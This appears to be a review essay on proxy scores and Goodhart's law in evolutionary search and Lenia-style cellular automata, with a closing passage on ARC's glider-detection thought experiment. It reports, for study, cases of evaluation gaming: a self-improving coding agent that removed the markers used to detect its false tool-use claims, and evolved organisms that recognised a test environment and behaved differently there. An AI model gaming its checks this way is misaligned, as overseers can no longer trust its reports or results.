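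Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs and that organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. They passed the test with a rate of zero but copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still speed up afterwards. Ofria's third version solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

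In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues evolved AI coding agents that rewrite their own code. In one experiment, they tried to stop the agents from falsely claiming to have used software tools. One agent instead got a high score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect false claims.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar warning about measures that become targets is a looser version of this statement. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants of the Goodhart effect, which they define as optimisation that breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

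*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy is inexact:

M = G + noise

Candidates with a high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have benefited from noise, so their G is usually lower than their M. If G and the noise are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a candidate with an M of 4 has an expected G of only 2. Choosing the candidate with the highest M is still the best policy here.

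*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The designer may have used a simplified formula whose missing terms were small among ordinary candidates but become large among extreme ones. Or the relationship itself may change past some point a:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a
G = M + y, where M > a

*Embedded Agency* (2019) says these two variants differ much as interpolation and extrapolation do, and notes that a sharp change is harder to anticipate than ordinary noise.

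*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the designer's intervention changes how the proxy and the goal are connected. For example, a teacher who alters the marks on a test raises the scores without improving anyone's learning. The designer can also break the connection by acting on a common cause of the proxy and the goal, or on a variable that lies causally between them.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different goals acts in ways that undermine the proxy. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The deleted target files fit this form, except that the program had no plan and selection kept it because of its score.

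*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional variant hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters to designers because noise alone makes a search less efficient but does not turn it against its purpose. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes this contrast precise. If the error between the measure and the goal is normally distributed, the law holds only weakly. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes. The measure and the goal then become negatively correlated among the highest scores, so a better score points to a worse candidate. A simulator fault that gives a few candidates enormous scores is an error of this second type.

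### A worked example in Lenia

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a designer wants a soliton that travels. The grid is 100 sites by 100, each rollout starts from a random patch 40 sites wide in the centre, and the program runs it for 400 steps. One possible score is the final mass. Another is displacement, the distance in sites between the pattern's centre of mass at the start and at the end. Four candidates give these results:

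| Candidate | Final mass | Displacement, steps 0 to 400 | Displacement, steps 200 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soliton moving 0.05 sites per step | 150 | 20 | 10 |
| Texture covering the whole grid | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Texture covering only the right half | 2,000 | 25 | 15 |
| Small still pattern near a corner of the starting patch | 50 | 23 | 0 |

Scoring by mass favours textures over the soliton, because a texture with an average value of 0.4 across the grid has 27 times the soliton's mass. Scoring by displacement of the centre of mass gives nothing to a texture that spreads evenly, but a texture that fills one half of the grid still beats the soliton, because its centre of mass ends up halfway between the middle and the edge, 25 sites from where it began.

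If the designer now rejects any pattern with a mass above 1,000, both textures are removed and the small still pattern comes first with a displacement of 23. It gets this score without travelling, because the rest of the patch died and the centre of mass shifted to the surviving piece. Measuring from step 200, much as Sims waited for his creatures to settle, reduces its score to 0 and puts the soliton first.

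The designer may not see the problem in a small trial. Suppose one in 20 random candidates is a soliton with a displacement between 0 and 20, one in 1,000 is a lopsided texture with a displacement of 25, and the rest have displacements below 5.

| Candidates tried | Expected number of solitons | Typical displacement of the best soliton | Chance that a lopsided texture comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
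| 20 | 1 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 5 | 17 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 19.6 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 20 | over 99.9% |

Candidates that score between 5 and 20 are all solitons, and the faster ones score higher. Candidates that score above 20 are all textures. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, because the score stops measuring soliton speed above 20. In a trial of 100 candidates, the score would probably appear to work, but a search through 10,000 would almost certainly return a texture. A genetic algorithm could find a texture sooner, because it breeds from the highest-scoring candidates.

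In *Flow-Lenia*, Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2022) optimised ordinary Lenia for the distance between the centre of mass at step 0 and at step 400. The search was unstable, and every pattern it produced exploded across the grid.

Jain, Shrestha and Nichele (2023), in *Capturing Emerging Complexity in Lenia*, rewarded variation. One of their scores is the standard deviation, across successive frames, of the number of sites above a threshold. They describe no test for whether a pattern stays localised. A pattern that floods the grid scores highly, while a soliton that glides without changing size scores zero because its count stays constant. The best run they selected for this score reached about 436, but a score like that could come from a pattern that was pulsing, flooding the grid or dying away.

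### Comparing the remedies

The obvious response is to correct the score, which works when the designer has made one identifiable mistake. Sims's settling period and the random order of food and poison both stopped the exploits they were meant to stop. But Krcah's second formula rewarded a new trick, Punch's physicists gave up after one correction, and Ofria needed three versions of the test. A correction removes an exploit that somebody has already noticed, but the search can still find others.

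Penalties and limits, such as Chan's survival filter for Lenia, exclude a whole class of candidates at once. *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity* (2024) sets a minimum mass, a maximum mass and a limit on variation in mass to exclude patterns that explode or evaporate. The designer has to choose these numbers, and a maximum mass low enough to exclude every texture may also exclude large solitons. Limits on shape can also let unintended patterns through. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) measures how closely a pattern's activity is concentrated around its centre of mass. A limit on this measure would separate a soliton from a texture, but the small still pattern in the worked example would pass easily.

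A search can also find ways around a limit. One GenProg project capped the processor time a program could use, to prevent endless calculation. The search produced programs that slept for ever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

Held-out tests, which use cases left out of the search, are good at exposing luck and shortcuts. They showed that block-expanding rules do little better than chance on large rings, and a random sequence of objects would have exposed the networks that ate every second object. They do not help if the scoring formula is wrong. Sims's falling creatures, for example, would fall just as well on new ground. The test must also be hard for the evolving organisms to recognise, as Ofria found. If a designer keeps revising the search until it passes the held-out test, that test becomes part of the score.

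Watching the simulated solutions can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Krcah's scores seemed to show great success until he watched the creatures, and Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to view their solutions regularly and to look for exploits as an opponent would. But a person can watch only a small share of the candidates, usually after the search has already concentrated on the wrong ones. Some failures, such as the impossible rock layers, can be recognised only with specialist knowledge. Using a trained network instead of a person saves time, but such networks misclassify some images that mean nothing to people.

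### Conserving mass in Flow-Lenia

A designer can also change the world's rules so that some unwanted patterns cannot occur. In ordinary Lenia, the update rule adds growth to each site separately, so mass can appear from nothing and vanish. This makes exploding and dying patterns common. Plantec and colleagues' Flow-Lenia keeps Lenia's kernels and growth functions but uses them to move existing mass.

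The program first calculates the same quantity that Lenia calls growth, here written U. It treats U as a map of how strongly each site attracts matter. It then gives the matter at every site a velocity:

F = (1 − α) ∇U − α ∇A

The term ∇U points in the direction where attraction rises most steeply, and ∇A points towards more crowded sites. The weight α rises from 0 to 1 as the mass at a site approaches a set limit. Sparse matter therefore moves towards attractive sites, while crowded matter spreads out.

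Finally, the program moves the contents of each site by F × Δt, spreads them over a small square, and divides them among the sites that the square overlaps. The shares always add up to 1, so a site sends out exactly what it held. For every channel:

total mass at t + Δt = total mass at t

In *Flow-Lenia*, Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) conserve total mass, so a pattern cannot vanish or fill the grid with new mass. They tested the effect by running the same 105 random parameter sets in ordinary Lenia and Flow-Lenia for 150 steps. In ordinary Lenia, most led to empty grids or exploding patterns. In Flow-Lenia, most led to localised patterns, although the parameters had not been selected to produce them.

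Simple scores became more useful in Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia that conserves mass. The displacement score had produced only exploding patterns in Lenia, but in Flow-Lenia it produced patterns that travel in a straight line. The search needed a much longer run with one channel than with two. Other searches found patterns that turn round, pass between obstacles or climb a chemical gradient. The score for climbing was the average concentration of the chemical, weighted by the pattern's mass at each point. In ordinary Lenia, a pattern could raise that average by dying everywhere except near the source, but in Flow-Lenia its mass has to move there.

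Conservation fixes the total mass but not its position. In the worked example, the starting patch has an average value of 0.5 and a mass of 800, so it could not grow into a texture with a mass of 2,000 or shrink to a remnant of 50. But the equation would still allow it to spread across the right half of the grid at an average value of 0.16, which again gives a displacement of 25. Plantec and colleagues saw scattered matter only rarely, after setting the parameters by hand to particular values. The evidence that Flow-Lenia favours localised patterns therefore comes from experiments, not from conservation alone.

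Conservation does not make a pattern interesting either. Many of Flow-Lenia's patterns stay still or move slowly, so the score still has to select the others. The score can also have loopholes. For the turning task, the researchers added the distances a pattern travelled in two successive periods to the angle between its two directions of travel. A pattern that barely moved could have produced a large angle by trembling, so they set the angle to zero unless the pattern had moved far enough in both periods.

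A program meant to conserve mass can fail to do so. Papadopoulos and Guichard (2025) point out in *MaCE* that Flow-Lenia loses mass if the flow is too fast, and that capping the speed prevents this but alters the behaviour. In their own rule, each site divides its mass among itself and its eight neighbours in proportion to e^(βU), where U is the attractiveness of the receiving site and β sets how strongly attractiveness affects the shares. The shares add up to 1 whatever the values of U, so the rule conserves mass without a speed cap.

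A strict conservation law also excludes some things a designer may want, such as patterns that grow. Plantec and colleagues therefore built a version in which patterns constantly lose mass and regain it by consuming food, and some patterns divided in two after eating. But once the total mass could change, it distorted their measurements again. This version and another, which regularly removes matter and adds new patterns, both scored higher than the standard one on two measures of evolutionary activity that depend on mass. When the researchers divided the scores by the total mass, the order reversed.

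### When an unexpected result is a discovery

Lehman and colleagues see the results in their collection as evidence that evolution is creative, which they define as producing something both original and effective. Those who see only failures disagree with them largely about what counts as "effective". The program that deleted the target files was effective at getting a high score but useless for anything else. It is right to call a result creative when it also does what the designer wanted, in the conditions where the designer needs it.

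Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that if it was damaged it could switch to one that still worked. Their program looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how much time each foot spends on the ground. For the combination in which no foot ever touches the ground, which they had assumed was impossible, the program found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. This was a real solution, because a robot with broken legs can use any gait that moves it.

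Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wondered whether the robots would arrive at a well-known design that steers by small corrections, but many spun towards the light in loops instead. Spinning worked at speeds where the standard design failed, tolerated differences between individual robots, and left them stuck in corners less often, although it looked wasteful. It probably evolved because far more settings produce spinning than careful steering. Exploits are often easy to find for the same reason, but spinning was useful too, so being easy to find doesn't by itself make a solution a failure.

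In other cases, whether a result counts as a success depends on how the designer means to use it. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, evolved programs in environments where good decisions required information from past experience, and one population evolved a mechanism for counting steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, the organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients and could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected even the best organism to take one wrong step at the end, but the counter stopped it exactly at the end of the trail. This solution is elegant if the trail's length stays the same, but a fixed count would stop the organism too early or too late on a trail of a different length.

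Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is harder to judge. It distinguished perfectly between two electrical signals, apparently with the help of components that were not connected to its main circuit. But it worked only on the particular chip used in the experiment and at the temperature of the laboratory. It successfully demonstrated what a chip can do, but would have failed as a design to manufacture.

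Even a plain exploit can be useful for another purpose. Feldt's landing software would have destroyed an aircraft, but it exposed a fault in the simulator. This led him to propose using evolution to test software.

Some designers set no target. In Tierra, which Tom Ray built in 1990, self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened. The first time it ran without crashing, parasites evolved that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves, followed by programs that resisted the parasites and others that stole the parasites' processor time. Ray considered the parasites a success because he had hoped for an alien tree of life, but a designer who had asked for efficient, independent copying might have called them an exploit.

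## Success as passing a set of tests

A designer who has no good formula for the target can list conditions that any acceptable pattern must meet, and discard any that fail one. Nobody can define a "lifelike agent" in Lenia, but it should at least not die, not fill the grid, stay in one piece, last, and move around. A program can check each condition, but a pattern that meets them all may still not be an agent.

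### What the usual filters admit and reject

Much of the filtering in Lenia goes back to *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, which sorts patterns into three kinds by their state after 200 steps. A pattern is dead if every cell is 0 or every cell is 1. An "animal" is a finite, connected patch of activity. Everything else is a "non-animal", usually a texture that covers the grid. Opposite edges of the grid connect, so the program can detect that a pattern isn't finite by checking whether its activity wraps around the grid and joins up with itself.

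*Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2025) builds on these tests to look for patterns that can travel among obstacles without falling apart. An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives the exact thresholds. After a rough check at 500 steps, the program runs each candidate for 2,000 steps on a 256 by 256 grid and applies five tests. The last two columns give examples of the mistakes each threshold allows.

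| Condition | Test | Can wrongly admit | Can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not vanished | Mass above 0 at the end | A pattern that dies later | A pattern that does something remarkable and then dies |
| Has not filled the grid | Mass below 6,400, about 10% of the maximum | A faint texture | A very large soliton |
| Keeps its mass | Average mass in the first and last 500 steps differs by no more than a factor of two | A pattern in slow decline | A pattern that grows slowly to its full size |
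| Is a single body | No pieces too far apart to influence each other | Two solitons travelling side by side | A soliton that copies itself |
| Moves | Centre of mass gets more than 100 sites from the start within 1,000 steps | A pattern that travels and then stops | A slow soliton, or one that moves in small circles |

Some of these mistakes can occur at modest values. A texture with an average value of 0.09 across the whole grid has a mass of about 5,900, so it falls under the limit. A pattern that loses half its mass every 1,600 steps also passes, because its mass differs by only a factor of 1.9 between the two periods, although less than 1% of it would remain after 11,000 steps. Hamon and colleagues call the limits in their rough check arbitrary, and kept them loose so that the check would reject almost no good patterns.

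The single-body test excludes more of what a designer might want. Chan's self-replicating solitons would fail it as soon as a copy drifted out of its parent's reach, and so would the solitons that emit smaller patterns. HighLife is a relative of the Game of Life in which a dead cell also comes alive if it has six live neighbours. People study it mainly for its replicator, a small pattern that turns into two copies of itself after twelve steps, and this test would discard it. But a filter that checks only mass, like CARL's, cannot distinguish one soliton from five.

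None of the five tests checks whether the pattern at the end is the same one as at the beginning, so a soliton that a collision has turned into a different soliton passes. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, needed to detect such changes, and noted that nothing in Lenia settles in advance where a creature begins and ends. They list a grid's non-zero values from highest to lowest and compare the list with that of a typical specimen:

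d(a, b) = (1/m) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The i-th values in the two lists are aᵢ and bᵢ, and both lists have length m. To set the threshold, Cool and colleagues took 5,400 snapshots of the soliton travelling undisturbed and used the median list as the typical specimen. The threshold is the largest distance between any snapshot and that median. The measure does not depend on where the values lie on the grid, so it does not change when the soliton moves or turns. It also cannot distinguish between differently shaped patterns that contain the same values.

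### Why no window is long enough

A pattern passes or fails each filter at some step, and it may change afterwards. Three patterns in the Game of Life, each starting from seven or fewer live cells, show how much the result can depend on that step.

| Pattern | What happens | State at step 100 | At step 1,000 | At step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die hard | Vanishes at step 130 | Alive | Dead | Dead |
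| R-pentomino | Settles at step 1,103 | Changing | Changing | Settled |
| Acorn | Settles at step 5,206 | Changing | Changing | Changing |

A filter with a window of 100 steps would count die hard as a survivor, although its last cell dies 30 steps later. With a window of 1,000 steps, the filter would class the R-pentomino with patterns that never settle, although it settles 103 steps later. The 2,000 steps that Hamon and colleagues used would be enough to classify both correctly, but not the acorn, which takes more than 4,000 steps to settle into 633 cells.

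No choice of window can solve this in general, because many questions about a cellular automaton's long-run behaviour are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case. In *Undecidability of CA Classification Schemes*, Culik and Yu proved this for the question of whether all finite starting patterns under a given rule eventually die down to the quiescent state. No program can therefore reliably sort rules into Wolfram's four classes of behaviour, even if it only has to choose between the two simplest.

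In a related result from 1992, Jarkko Kari proved that nilpotency is undecidable for one-dimensional automata. A rule is nilpotent if every starting state, including infinite ones, ends in the same blank state. According to *Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata* (2009), he also showed that nilpotency is the easiest of all questions about a rule's limit set, the set of states that can still occur after any number of steps. So no program can decide whether a rule's limit set has a given property if some rules' limit sets have it and others don't.

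These theorems are about whole rules, but a filter usually judges one starting pattern. In the Game of Life, no test can always tell whether a pattern will eventually stop changing, because the Game can run any computer program, with gliders carrying the signals. Someone could build a pattern that runs a chosen program and goes still when the program finishes, so such a test would also tell whether that program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

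A rollout can prove that a pattern dies, but unless the pattern repeats exactly, it can't prove that the pattern lasts indefinitely. Exact repetition is hard to show for Lenia's fluctuating solitons.

Strictly speaking, undecidability does not apply to a grid of fixed size, because it has a finite number of states. Every run must eventually repeat a state, and a program could run until that happens. But a 256 by 256 Game of Life grid has 2^65,536 states, so there is no useful limit on how long that might take. Connecting the grid's edges can also change the outcome. A glider then returns to its starting point after 1,024 steps, so the first glider from the R-pentomino could hit the debris before the debris has settled.

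*Undecidability in cellular automata*, from Wolfram Science, reports that for one-dimensional automata, questions about a finite number of steps tend to be decidable, while almost all questions about ultimate behaviour are not. A filter can therefore show that a soliton survived 2,000 steps, but the claim that it is stable needs other kinds of evidence. Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for unlimited stability. Their 2,000-step test is still 40 times as long as the 50 steps used in their search, so it is a good check on patterns that look right only when the search measures them, like the neural automata whose lizard formed on time and then decayed.

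### A search for sensorimotor agents

Hamon and colleagues say a system has sensorimotor agency if it forms its own body, maintains itself as an individual, and behaves functionally towards its surroundings. They wanted to find Lenia rules that would produce such a system in a world that starts with no bodies or sensors.

Their world has two channels. One contains fixed obstacles, and a hand-written rule destroys any matter that overlaps them. The other runs a version of Lenia with ten kernels, each with its own growth function. The search could adjust 130 numbers in these rules and all 1,600 values of a 40 by 40 starting patch. The rules carry no information about obstacles over a distance, so a pattern can respond to an obstacle only after the obstacle has disturbed the pattern's matter.

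In each round, the goal was a position on the grid that the pattern's centre of mass should reach after 50 steps. The program tried to lower this loss:

L = average over all sites of (A(50) − D)²

A(50) is the Lenia channel at step 50, and D is an image of a small disc centred on the goal. The disc has a value of 0.9 within 5 sites of its centre and 0.135 between 5 and 10 sites, and the rest of the image is 0. Matter outside the disc and missing matter inside it both raise the loss. Exploding and dying patterns therefore have a high loss even if their centre of mass is in the right place, whereas scores based on displacement alone could reward such patterns. The program worked backwards through the 50 steps to calculate its adjustments, as with the lizard-growing automata.

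This calculation gives no useful direction if the pattern and the disc do not overlap, because a compact pattern that stops 30 sites short has the same loss as an identical one that stops 100 sites short. Hamon and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a series of training tasks that become harder as results improve. Using a method called goal exploration, the program usually chose goals slightly beyond the positions it had already reached, and began each attempt from a stored result that had come close to the goal.

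The starting patch was in the left half of the grid, which had no obstacles. Early goals were nearby, so any localised pattern that drifted a little could reach them. Later goals were further away but still had to be reached in 50 steps, which favoured faster patterns. Eventually the goals moved into the right half, which contained eight disc-shaped obstacles with a radius of 10 sites. The program placed them in new positions for every rollout, so a pattern could not rely on one safe route and had to recover from collisions.

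Hamon and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Solitons trained without obstacles were faster but much less robust, especially against moving obstacles. When the researchers replaced the calculated adjustments with random mutation, most attempts ended in explosions or empty grids. Choosing goals at random from the whole grid produced 110 moving solitons, compared with 486 for the full method on the same budget.

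Every moving soliton then went through 50 rollouts of 2,000 steps, each with 24 obstacles. One obstacle always lay at a point the soliton had reached in an empty grid, so that the soliton would probably hit something. A soliton's robustness is the share of rollouts after which it still passed the filter, leaving out the movement test. Hamon and colleagues call a moving soliton a sensorimotor agent if its robustness is at least 0.95, meaning it survived at least 48 of the 50 rollouts.

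### Guided search against random search

For comparison, the researchers drew rules and starting patches at random, using the same number of simulations. They ran each method ten times.

| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts used in searching | about 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Results stored and filtered | 1,600 | 117,000 |
| Moving solitons | 486 | 30 |
| Robust moving solitons | 261 | 20 |
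| Robust share of moving solitons | 54% | 67% |
| Rollouts per robust moving soliton | about 450 | 5,850 |

Guided search found 13 times as many robust solitons as random search for the same amount of simulation. The raw rates, 486 out of 1,600 for guided search and 30 out of 117,000 for random search, aren't comparable because each stored result of the guided search took many rollouts to produce. However, the moving solitons found by random search were more likely to be robust. Guided search therefore suits a designer who wants a large collection, but someone studying how often movement and robustness occur together would rank random search higher.

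But the difference between 67% and 54% is weak evidence. Random search found only 30 solitons, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. The 486 solitons from guided search are also not independent, because many descend from the same earlier results. Two of the ten runs supplied 183 of the 261 robust solitons. In one of them, 91 of the 93 moving solitons were robust. In another run, 2 of 54 were, and one run found none.

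The robustness score also favours slow patterns, which are likely to hit fewer obstacles in 2,000 steps. The ten best solitons from random search averaged 0.53 sites per step, compared with 1.94 for the ten best from guided search. All 91 solitons that averaged more than one site per step among obstacles came from guided search. Guided search would clearly score higher on a measure that combined speed and survival.

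### All possible disturbances, or a sample

The robustness score is a proxy for a living system's cognitive domain, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined as the set of all interactions the system can undergo without losing its identity. They applied the word "cognitive" to all living things, even those without a nervous system.

Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, tested how every possible arrangement of the 24 cells immediately around a glider affects it after one step. Each cell can be live or dead, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, arrangements for each of the two shapes between which a glider alternates. For one shape, 99.57% of the arrangements were lethal, and for the other, 99.87%. The rest fell into six classes according to what the glider became next. Some left its course unchanged, while others turned or reversed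 it.

Beer maps which disturbances a glider survives and how each one changes it. Hamon and colleagues reduce the idea to a single number, the share of possible disturbances that a pattern survives, and estimate it from a sample. They could not test every disturbance in Lenia, because a kernel in their system can reach up to 40 sites in each direction, so thousands of sites may affect a soliton, and each can take any value between 0 and 1. A soliton also has no complete list of valid forms to check the outcome against, whereas a glider has exactly 16, counting rotations and reflections.

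Any such share depends on which disturbances the tester counts and how often each is counted. Beer's figures make the glider seem very fragile because most of the 16.8 million surroundings are crowded with live cells, but in an empty grid a glider travels forever. A soliton's robustness of 0.95 likewise depends on the particular obstacles used in the test.

Some of the limits that define survival are also more arbitrary than others. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, distinguish limits that a researcher imposes from limits that arise from how the system itself works. Hamon and colleagues' maximum mass is an imposed limit, since a soliton's mass can rise from 6,399 to 6,401 without any other change. A glider's limits arise from how it works, because outside them its cells no longer produce another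 glider.

Hamon and colleagues tested how far the solitons' robustness extended beyond training by exposing them to nine types of disturbance at five strengths each, with ten trials per setting. The table gives the average share of trials that the ten best solitons from each method survived. The last column is for single-channel solitons from Chan's catalogue.

| Disturbance | Guided search | Random search | Chan's catalogue |
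|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fixed obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Obstacles moving 1 site per step | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Obstacles moving 2 sites per step | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Strongest noise in the starting patch | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Soliton shrunk to 15% of its size | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Moderate noise in every update | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Stronger noise in every update | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

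Solitons from guided search did far better against moving obstacles, which none had met in training. Part of their lead comes from selection, since the researchers chose the ten best from 261 robust solitons in the guided search but from only 20 in the random search. But even the wider group of 91 fast solitons survived 81% of trials with obstacles moving at one site per step, about twice the rate for random search. Constant noise reversed the order, and the solitons from Chan's catalogue survived best. A designer who had tested only with noise would have concluded that guided search made solitons more fragile.

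### Whether a survivor is an agent

Hamon and colleagues used the word "agent" more narrowly in the second version of their paper. In the 2024 version, they called their set of tests an "agency filter", and a soliton could pass it and count as an agent without moving. In the 2025 version, they renamed it a "stable soliton filter" and reserved "sensorimotor agent" for solitons that also move and reach a robustness of 0.95.

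The best argument for the word is that the solitons cope with situations they never met during the search. They survived among walls and dead ends that the researchers drew by hand. When the researchers erased part of one soliton in an empty grid, it regrew the missing part and set off in a new direction. The search therefore found more than patterns suited to a few obstacle layouts. The erasure also shows how the solitons steer. Damage upsets the balance between growth at the front and decay at the back, and the soliton is facing another way by the time it has recovered its shape.

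But the robustness score measures only survival. A soliton that stops at the first obstacle and stays there scores as well as one that finds a way past, because the movement test applies only to the rollout without obstacles. In two of the ten runs, six solitons qualified as robust although none averaged more than 0.3 sites per step among obstacles. Hamon and colleagues take the term "sensorimotor agency" from Ezequiel Di Paolo, and they say he ties it to standards of skilful action that go beyond survival. Their speed measurements are relevant to those standards, but speed is not part of their threshold for calling something an agent.

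Cool and colleagues give another reason for caution. They took four moving solitons from Chan's catalogue, which nobody had selected for avoidance, and placed them in ten environments with "blind" regions. Near a blind region, each site's weighted average excludes the region and gives the visible sites more weight to compensate. They started each soliton in 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blind regions or skirt their edges, while the fourth usually died on contact.

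They then blocked a small square at each point of a soliton's body in turn. The soliton generally turned away from the blocked side. It made large turns only when it became badly distorted and took a long time to recover, so the points where a disturbance steered it lay close to those where a disturbance killed it. Cool and colleagues explain the avoidance in terms of attractors, saying that a disturbed soliton returns to its usual shape but that nothing restores its old heading.

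So avoiding a hazard does not show that a search has found a new kind of pattern, and a pattern that avoids one hazard may not cope with another. The Orbium, Lenia's counterpart of the glider, was the best soliton at avoiding blind regions, but it often dies when it hits Hamon and colleagues' obstacles.

Everything that happens in Lenia has a mechanical explanation, so having one does not by itself rule out agency. Both groups treat agency as a matter of degree, so a soliton that recovers and changes course has more of it than one that breaks up. The tests support calling these patterns robust moving solitons, but calling them agents in the ordinary sense, with aims of their own, would require behaviour that does more than keep the body intact. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding a need for food, or dangers that a pattern could anticipate only by using some form of memory. A soliton that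 had to risk damage to reach food could fail by avoiding that risk, so surviving a short trial would no longer be enough to count as success.

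## Defining a pattern by its causes or its organisation

The Lenia filters select patterns by their measurements. The designer therefore has to know beforehand what a good pattern looks like, and a pattern can have the right measurements for the wrong reason. A few researchers have instead tried to define patterns by what produces them, by how far they determine their own future, or by their tendency to return to a particular state. Nearly all of this work is about recognising patterns. Researchers have mostly not tested whether the definitions would still identify the right patterns if they were used as the goal of a search.

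### Finding a glider without describing one

The most detailed causal definition comes from ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, does theoretical work on AI safety. Its thought experiment involves scientists who cannot see the grid and do not know the rule. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At every step, each sensor reports whether its own cell is live, and each "fires" on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on this share of steps:

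0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001%

The scientists see it on 0.01% of steps, 100 times as often. They suppose that an object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing that it consists of five live cells.

They then train a model to predict the readings. ARC assumes that the model fills a grid at random with 10% of the cells live, runs the Game of Life for 1,000 steps, and reports the states of the two cells. Since the model reproduces the excess, the cause must occur somewhere in its calculation. To find it, ARC looks for a heuristic argument, which is an estimate that treats events as independent until someone points out a connection.

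The crudest argument treats every cell as independent at every step. The share of live cells then falls from 10% to about 5% after one step and 0.75% after two, and keeps falling faster. In reality, live cells cluster together and some settle into small lasting patterns called ash. The argument also treats the two sensors as unrelated, so it explains none of the excess. ARC therefore adds a chain of events:

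1. At any given place, the starting grid contains the five cells of a glider with a probability of about 0.004%.
2. Few other cells stay alive, so the glider's path is probably clear.
3. By the rule of the Game of Life, a glider on the right diagonal with a clear path passes through A and reaches B 100 steps later.

The predicted rate is now about 0.004%, 40 times the rate for unrelated sensors but less than half the observed rate. The estimate leaves out gliders that form later and underestimates the ash in their way. ARC did not try to refine it, because even this rough version shows what connects the sensors.

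### Turning the explanation into a detector

The argument depends on two conditions, that a glider's five cells appeared and that nothing interfered. In a new case, a program checks the model's grid and attributes the readings to a glider if both conditions held.

In this example, the scientists could read the argument and learn what a glider looks like. ARC wants a check that works without anyone doing this, because it is mainly interested in AI models too large for anyone to understand. If such a model predicts that a camera will show a diamond still in its vault, ARC wants to know whether the prediction is based on the diamond being there or on someone tampering with the camera.

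A fuller argument would list several causes. ARC imagines that gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and that slow-settling acorns explain the other 0.01%. A detector that accepted every listed cause would accept acorns too. ARC's rule is stricter:

accept a new case only if every argument that explains at least 99.9% of the training correlation also covers it

An argument that leaves out acorns still explains 99.99% of the correlation, but it does not cover readings that an acorn produced. The detector therefore rejects them. ARC also gives its expected verdicts on some harder cases:

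| What happens between the sensors | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| One glider passes through A and a different one through B | Not a glider |
| A glider hits debris after A, and the collision creates a new glider heading for B | Not a glider |
| A glider hits debris and begins to break up, but a second collision restores it | Probably not a glider |
| A gun fired the glider | Hopefully a glider |
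| A machine clears debris out of the glider's way | Hopefully a glider |

ARC is confident about coincidences and replacements, because no single glider travelled a clear path in either case. But the detector would have to accept the restored glider if collisions of that kind were common enough in the training data.

ARC also points out that someone could build a machine in the Game of Life to convince the scientists that a glider is present, at least if the sensors are patterns on the grid. Such machines would explain only a tiny part of the correlation, so the 99.9% rule should reject them as it rejects acorns. This works only while imitations are rare in the training data, so a designer who retrained the detector on patterns the search had found could lose the protection.

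The gun is a harder case because ARC's argument includes the claim that gliders appear by chance in the starting grid. A gun's glider has a different origin, so the argument does not cover it and the detector rejects it. Rejecting it would be reasonable for an anomaly detector, but the scientists wanted a glider detector. Labelled examples of guns would solve the problem, but worlds that contain guns may also contain machines that can fool the labeller.

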